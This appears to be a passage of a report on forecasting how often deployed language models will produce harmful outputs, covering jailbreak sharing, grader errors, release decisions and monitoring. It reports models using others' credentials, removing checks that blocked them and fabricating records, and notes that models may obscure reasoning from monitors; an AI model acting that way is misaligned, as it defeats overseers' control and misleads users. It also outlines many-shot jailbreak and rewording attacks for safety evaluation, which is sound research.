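With p̄ = 0.00000133 and p_J = 0.2, copies of the jailbreak produce most of the harmful outputs once they exceed about one query in 150,000. Worst-query risk stays the same, because copying a query does not change the highest elicitation probability. A developer who forecasts only worst-query risk would therefore learn how effective the best jailbreak is likely to be, but not how much harm it will do once people share it. That harm depends on how fast people share the jailbreak and how fast the developer blocks it, and none of the forecasting methods model either rate.

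Attackers who read each refusal and adjust their next attempt generally need far fewer queries than attackers who vary a request at random. Combining methods can also reduce the number of queries, even if the attacker doesn't react to refusals. Hughes and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet randomly varied requests, each preceded by a long series of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Adding the examples cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% attack success rate (ASR) from 6,000 to 274. (The paper calls this a 28-fold improvement, but those two numbers give about 22-fold.) The power law fitted to the attack without the examples predicts an ASR of only about 51% at 274 attempts. That forecast would have been accurate for the original attack but far too low for an attacker who added the examples.

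Ordinary users can shift the mix by wording the same question differently. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had an elicitation probability of about one in 8 million for the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 0.28 for its riskiest rewording. If 1% of the people asking that question used the riskiest wording, the mean elicitation probability would be about 0.0028, more than 20,000 times the value for the original wording. The real effect would probably be smaller, since this is the riskiest of 25 rewordings, but it can't be estimated from an evaluation set with one wording per question.

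The mix also changes over time. Williams and colleagues list several causes, including world events, new tools that connect to the model, seasonal habits and changes to privacy settings that alter which conversations a developer may replay. The 2.5-fold limit they found on errors from such changes covers only ordinary drift between versions of one chatbot, not an attacker's campaign.

Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test. They note that a beta test only partly solves the problem, since it can't reflect later changes. A beta test is also a weak guide to how much users will copy jailbreaks from each other, because a jailbreak has little opportunity to spread among a few thousand testers.

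For harms that come only from a particular kind of request, the projected number is proportional to that kind's share of traffic. If a model answers 1% of requests for phishing emails on a benchmark, and such requests make up one query in 100,000, a billion queries would yield 100 harmful emails. If they make up one query in 1,000, the projection rises to 10,000. A developer can measure this share well from its own traffic, unlike the shape of the tail, and it is probably the easiest of these uncertainties to reduce.

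### Errors by the grader

Graders make two kinds of mistakes. The sensitivity s is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true rate of harmful outputs is q, the share the grader flags is

r = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Suppose that one output in a million is harmful, that the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs, and that it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. The measured rate is then 0.0001009, about 100 times the true rate. A billion outputs would contain 1,000 harmful ones, but the developer would project about 100,000. Low sensitivity matters much less than false positives, since a grader that missed half of all harmful outputs would only halve the part of the measured rate that comes from correctly flagged outputs.

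A developer who knows s and f can solve for q:

q = (r − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.0001009 − 0.0001)/(0.9 − 0.0001), or one in a million, which is the true rate.

The correction fails when f is much larger than q, because the answer is then a small difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the developer estimates f by running the grader on 100,000 outputs known to be harmless, and it flags ten. That count is consistent with a true f anywhere from about 0.00005 to 0.00018. Using the low end in the formula gives a harmful-output rate nearly 60 times too high, and using the high end gives a negative rate. Estimating q requires measuring f to within about 1% of its value, which would take around 100 million outputs known to be harmless. Measuring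 r as precisely would take about as many graded outputs.

The formula also assumes that f is the same in calibration and deployment, but false alarms depend on what the model is talking about. A grader may be more likely to wrongly flag a refusal that names a poison than a cake recipe, so an f measured on refusals to benchmark requests could be far too high for ordinary traffic.

Checking the flagged outputs by hand works better when harm is rare. If the developer grades 10 million outputs in the example, the grader flags about 1,000 harmless ones and 9 of the 10 harmful ones, which a person can read in a few days. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every output their grader flagged for this reason. But human reviewers also make mistakes, and one who wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless outputs would add 10 false cases to the 9 real ones. Reading flagged outputs also reveals nothing about the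 harmful ones the grader missed.

False positives can lower the risk projected by the tail fit because they put a floor under every measured elicitation probability, which makes queries with very different true probabilities look alike. In the invented example, with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 and, for simplicity, perfect sensitivity, the one-in-100 query would have a measured probability of 0.000101 instead of its true 0.000001. The one-in-1,000 query would have a measured probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. The line through these measured values is nearly flat, so it gives a worst-query risk of 0.005 at a billion queries instead of 0.45.

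The same grader would raise the measured mean to about 0.0001, or 101,000 harmful outputs per billion instead of 1,330. This one error makes the count about 76 times too high and the forecast success rate of the best jailbreak about 95 times too low. The developer would conclude that the model fails often but never reliably, when it actually fails rarely but has a few queries that work almost half the time. This is a good reason to check the outputs behind the ten highest scores by hand, even if the developer checks nothing else.

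Jones and colleagues avoided the floor in most of their tests because they computed the exact probability of one sentence, which requires no grader. A developer who samples outputs has to choose a threshold for counting them as harmful, and that choice changes every later number. Angell and colleagues used a small grader model that returns one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. One output warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then began to list the steps. It scored 0.75, so it would have counted as safe under a threshold of 1.

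Sensitivity is harder to check than the false-positive rate because someone has to find the harmful outputs that the grader missed. It can also fall without warning when the model changes. Williams and colleagues used several graders that read the model's written reasoning to decide whether it was deceiving the user. They caution that future models may write less legible reasoning, skip steps or learn to obscure their intent. If such a grader went from catching 90% of deceptive replies to catching 30%, the measured rate would drop to a third of its previous value with no change in the model's behavior.

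## How such projections are used in release decisions

Developers have published little about how they use projected rates, and what they have published suggests that they usually base release decisions on other evidence. OpenAI says that deployment simulation has already informed its mitigations and deployment decisions, but it does not name a specific decision. In the same post, it says that the test it currently uses for system cards and launch decisions is an older one, Challenging Prompts. It expects to use simulation more as the software becomes easier to run.

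OpenAI is cautious because the replay's predictions are occasionally far off. If the replay predicts a large increase in some misbehavior, staff have to consider whether the increase is real or an artifact of the method. Williams and colleagues say that errors like the 21-fold one on calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A predicted increase does not automatically stop a release. In OpenAI's tests on replayed coding tasks, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and doesn't explain in its post how it weighed that result.

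OpenAI took the rates in its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 system cards directly from replayed conversations and did not extrapolate a tail. Neither OpenAI's accounts of deployment simulation nor the paper by Jones and colleagues describes a release decision based on a rate extrapolated beyond the tested volume. Developers may use such forecasts internally, and Anthropic's later system cards and risk reports would be the place to check for uses of the tail fit.

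Published forecasts are useful to outsiders only if the developer later publishes the outcomes too. OpenAI put its harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 in the system card and published the observed rate months later in a research paper. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing both in system cards so that readers can judge how far to trust the next forecast.

### What the release rules require

The formal rules allow a projected rate as evidence but do not require one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. A low projected rate could support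 the judgment that a risk is small enough, but the framework sets no maximum rate.

OpenAI has since added reviews at earlier stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company says it holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the evidence behind such decisions as evaluation results, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing.

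In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some that it uses only internally. Under the EU code, published in July 2025, developers estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either as a number or as a qualitative rating. A developer could therefore probably comply without projecting a count of harmful outputs.

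### A decision with a tenfold uncertainty

To use a projection, a developer has to decide how many harmful outputs are tolerable and put an uncertainty interval around the forecast. It is best to set the limit before seeing the forecast, because developers can easily find reasons to tolerate whatever number it gives.

In this invented example, a developer expects a released model to answer a billion queries in its first three months. The harm is a convincing scam email that the model should have refused to write. The forecast mean probability that a query elicits one is 2 in 10 million, which gives 200 scam emails. The developer believes the forecast could be off by a factor of ten either way, so the interval runs from 20 to 2,000. A factor of ten is larger than the typical error of OpenAI's replay and smaller than the average error of Anthropic's worst-query forecasts.

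| Tolerable number | Position relative to the forecast | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Above the whole interval | Release |
| 500 | Between the central forecast and the high end | Release in stages and monitor |
| 50 | Between the low end and the central forecast | Restrict access or add safeguards |
| 10 | Below the whole interval | Delay until the model or its safeguards improve |

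A more precise forecast would probably not change the choice in the top or bottom row, so the developer has no reason to seek one. The uncertainty matters only if the tolerable number lies between 20 and 2,000.

A central forecast of 200 emails is well below a tolerable number of 500, but the average over the developer's uncertainty can still exceed that limit. Suppose the uncertainty is log-normal, with a 90% chance that the true expected number lies between 20 and 2,000. There is then a 26% chance that the true expected number exceeds 500, and the average over all the possibilities is about 530. This average is much higher than the central forecast because errors on the high side add far more than errors on the low side remove. The ends of the interval, for example, are 1,800 emails above the forecast and 180 below it. A developer who compares only the central forecast with the limit will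 therefore accept more expected harm than intended.

One remedy is to restrict the release. If the model answers only 250 million queries, the high end of the interval falls to 500, which is within the limit. A filter that blocks three quarters of the scam emails would have the same effect at full volume.

Another option is to release the model to 5% of traffic, or 50 million queries, and count the scam emails it writes. The forecast for this stage is 10. If the developer finds 10, the 95% interval for the expected count is about 5 to 18, or 100 to 370 per billion queries, and the full release can go ahead. If it finds 40, the interval is about 570 to 1,090 per billion, and the release should stop there. Either result narrows the interval from a hundredfold range to a fourfold range or less, though the model may write a few dozen scam emails during the test.

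The count of harmful outputs is reliable only if someone reads the flagged ones, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would raise about 5,000 false alarms across 50 million harmless outputs. The count also cannot account for a scam prompt that spreads online after the full release.

### When one failure is too many

The chance of at least one scam email is almost 100% across the whole interval, so only the count helps the developer decide. For a failure that could kill many people, the developer needs the chance of at least one instead. Suppose the harm is working instructions for a biological weapon, and the forecast probability is a thousand times lower, at 2 in 10 billion, with the same tenfold uncertainty.

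| Over one billion queries | Low end | Central forecast | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails, expected number | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Scam emails, chance of at least one | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Weapon instructions, expected number | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Weapon instructions, chance of at least one | 2% | 18% | 86% |

If the developer will accept no more than a 1% chance of any such output, even the low end is too high. The model could answer only about 50 million queries before reaching that limit at the central forecast, and 5 million at the high end. The developer could restrict the model to a small group of vetted users, but that would also change the mix of queries and therefore the forecast.

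A staged release does little to help here. At the central forecast, the model has a 99% chance of answering 50 million queries without a failure, so getting through a first stage of that size with none would provide almost no evidence. By the rule of three, it would only bound the expected number of failures at 60 per billion queries. If a failure did occur, monitoring would report it only after the harm had become possible.

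How accurate a projection must be before release also depends on the severity of the harm. A developer can easily correct a wrong forecast about scam emails after release, but a forecast about weapon instructions has to be right beforehand. The probabilities in the weapons case are too small for anyone to have tested the forecasting methods on realistic outputs, so a developer would do better to add safeguards than to refine the forecast.

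### From harmful outputs to expected harm

An output that explains how to cause harm leads to harm only if someone acts on it, and most attempts would fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could use safeguard tests to estimate annual harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's hypothetical developer aims to show that an assistant adds less than some threshold T to expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year.

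Experts first write a set of requests that a malicious novice would need answered. A paid red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets through in a given time. The developer then estimates the annual risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year to cause the harm, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant and again with the protected assistant, and the difference is the harm that the release adds. (The formula printed for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

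The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. A person who would send Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to send r requests. Jailbreaking adds E(r) days, so reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people make an attempt each year. Forty give up after 60 days and ten after 150 days. Jailbreaking adds 90 days to a 60-day project, so the ten persistent people get as far as they would have in 60 days without safeguards. The other forty run out of time and do no better than they would have without an assistant.

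| | Success rate, 60-day attempts | Success rate, 150-day attempts | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 5% | 1.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.24 |

If each success does $100 million of damage, the protected assistant adds $15 million of harm a year and the unprotected one adds $121 million. With T at $20 million, the developer could release only the protected version. But both estimates are proportional to the number of attempts, which comes from expert judgment. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the protected assistant's added harm could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $150 million a year. That range includes T, so the middle rows of the decision table apply again.

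The model does not require projecting to billions of queries, because it does not include ordinary traffic. It still requires extrapolating from the time the red team spent to the longer time a determined attacker might spend. Clymer and colleagues consider this difficult enough that they recommend testing the safeguards continuously after release, perhaps through a program that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Their red team also searches social media and black markets for methods that others have found.

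Clymer and colleagues describe a plan in which the developer does not release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and corrects the deployment within a month if later tests show the risk heading past that threshold. They simulated a sudden jailbreak that defeated every safeguard, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. That result depends on the harm developing slowly. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and they call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that a developer who picks the cautious value for every parameter may end up "crying wolf".

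Developers are starting to include safety cases in their stated plans, but mostly without extrapolating evaluation results to deployment volumes. Anthropic has written that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but doubts that anyone can guarantee real-world safety mathematically. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this training stage, not deployment. Projections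 could inform one of the guidelines, which says developers should track how often models recognize a test and set thresholds that block further progress.

### Updating the forecast during deployment

Jones and colleagues propose to keep refitting the tail line on live queries to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk, but they have not reported trying this. The invented tail from the earlier sections shows how it would work.

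On that line, the worst-query risk reaches 0.1 at about 2.6 million queries. If the model receives 100,000 queries a day on the dangerous topic, the developer has 26 days before it should expect a query that produces the harmful output a tenth of the time. For the first day's queries, the line predicts an elicitation probability of 0.0022 for the one-in-10,000 query and 0.017 for the one-in-100,000 query. If that day's ten highest scores instead lie on a line from 0.0022 to 0.05, the refitted line reaches 0.1 at about 230,000 queries, and the developer has little more than a day left.

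Such a warning is useful only if the developer has time to respond. If responding takes a month, as Clymer and colleagues assume, even the original 26 days would be too short, and the developer should add safeguards before release. Setting the alarm at a lower elicitation probability would give the developer more time. On the original line, the risk reaches 0.01 at about 51,000 queries, in the middle of the first day. An alarm at that point would come far earlier than the developer needs and would probably cause false alarms. Growing the deployment more slowly would help more.

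Unlike a single forecast before release, live forecasts use the current mix of real users' queries, and the developer can check whether the scores follow the fitted line as the number of queries grows. They can also extrapolate over a shorter range, since a billion queries is 100 times a sample of 10 million live queries but a million times a test of 1,000.

They also take a lot of compute, because the developer has to measure an elicitation probability for each live query. Measuring only the queries that a filter marks as risky would save most of that compute but would miss dangerous queries that look harmless. Refitting also cannot anticipate a new jailbreak that works on nearly every attempt. If the highest score jumps from 0.05 to 0.9 in an hour, the developer learns of the jailbreak only once the score has jumped.

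### Forecasts, stress tests and monitoring

Forecasts are useful in release decisions because a test that finds no failures can still miss ones that would appear at deployment volume. A developer who ignores the difference in volume is in effect forecasting that there will be none. Jones and colleagues present their forecasts as a way to find and fix rare failures before a release exposes users to them. An explicit forecast can also be publicly shown to be wrong, which makes it easier to hold a developer to it than to a statement that testing raised no serious concerns. OpenAI adds that widening the coverage of a simulation takes more computation, whereas widening a hand-written test takes more staff time.

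Evaluation samples may miss the failures that matter most. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that some consequential failures are too rare to appear in routine traffic, depend on conditions its tests do not cover, or are too harmful to risk in deployment. To find these, it uses auditor agents, which are models with a large computing budget that repeatedly alter a task until the model under test misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating lost records without telling the user.

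This kind of stress test shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find a failure too rare ever to occur in use, or miss a common one because it searched the wrong kinds of input. Almost any model will write a scam email under enough pressure, so a test showing that one did is hard to act on without knowing the frequency. For weapon instructions, the possibility alone is a reason to add safeguards, and a developer would be unwise to dismiss it because the projected rate is low.

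Monitoring after release can catch failures that nobody thought to forecast. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole task histories and then restored limited access. Projections from the earlier tests could not have predicted these failures, because a projection covers only the behaviors the developer measures.

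Developers can also use data from deployment to correct their tests. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how testers will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a forecast based on those tests would have overstated how often the models ignored warnings but ranked them in roughly the right order.

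Monitoring also misses some misbehavior, and a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the model would have done next. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take a long time to appear and that its employees' work differs from its customers'. A rough forecast followed by a staged, monitored release is sensible for harms that a developer can tolerate in small numbers and stop quickly. Where one failure would be catastrophic, a high projection is a good reason to delay, but a low one is a poor reason to release because nobody can check it at the rates that matter.
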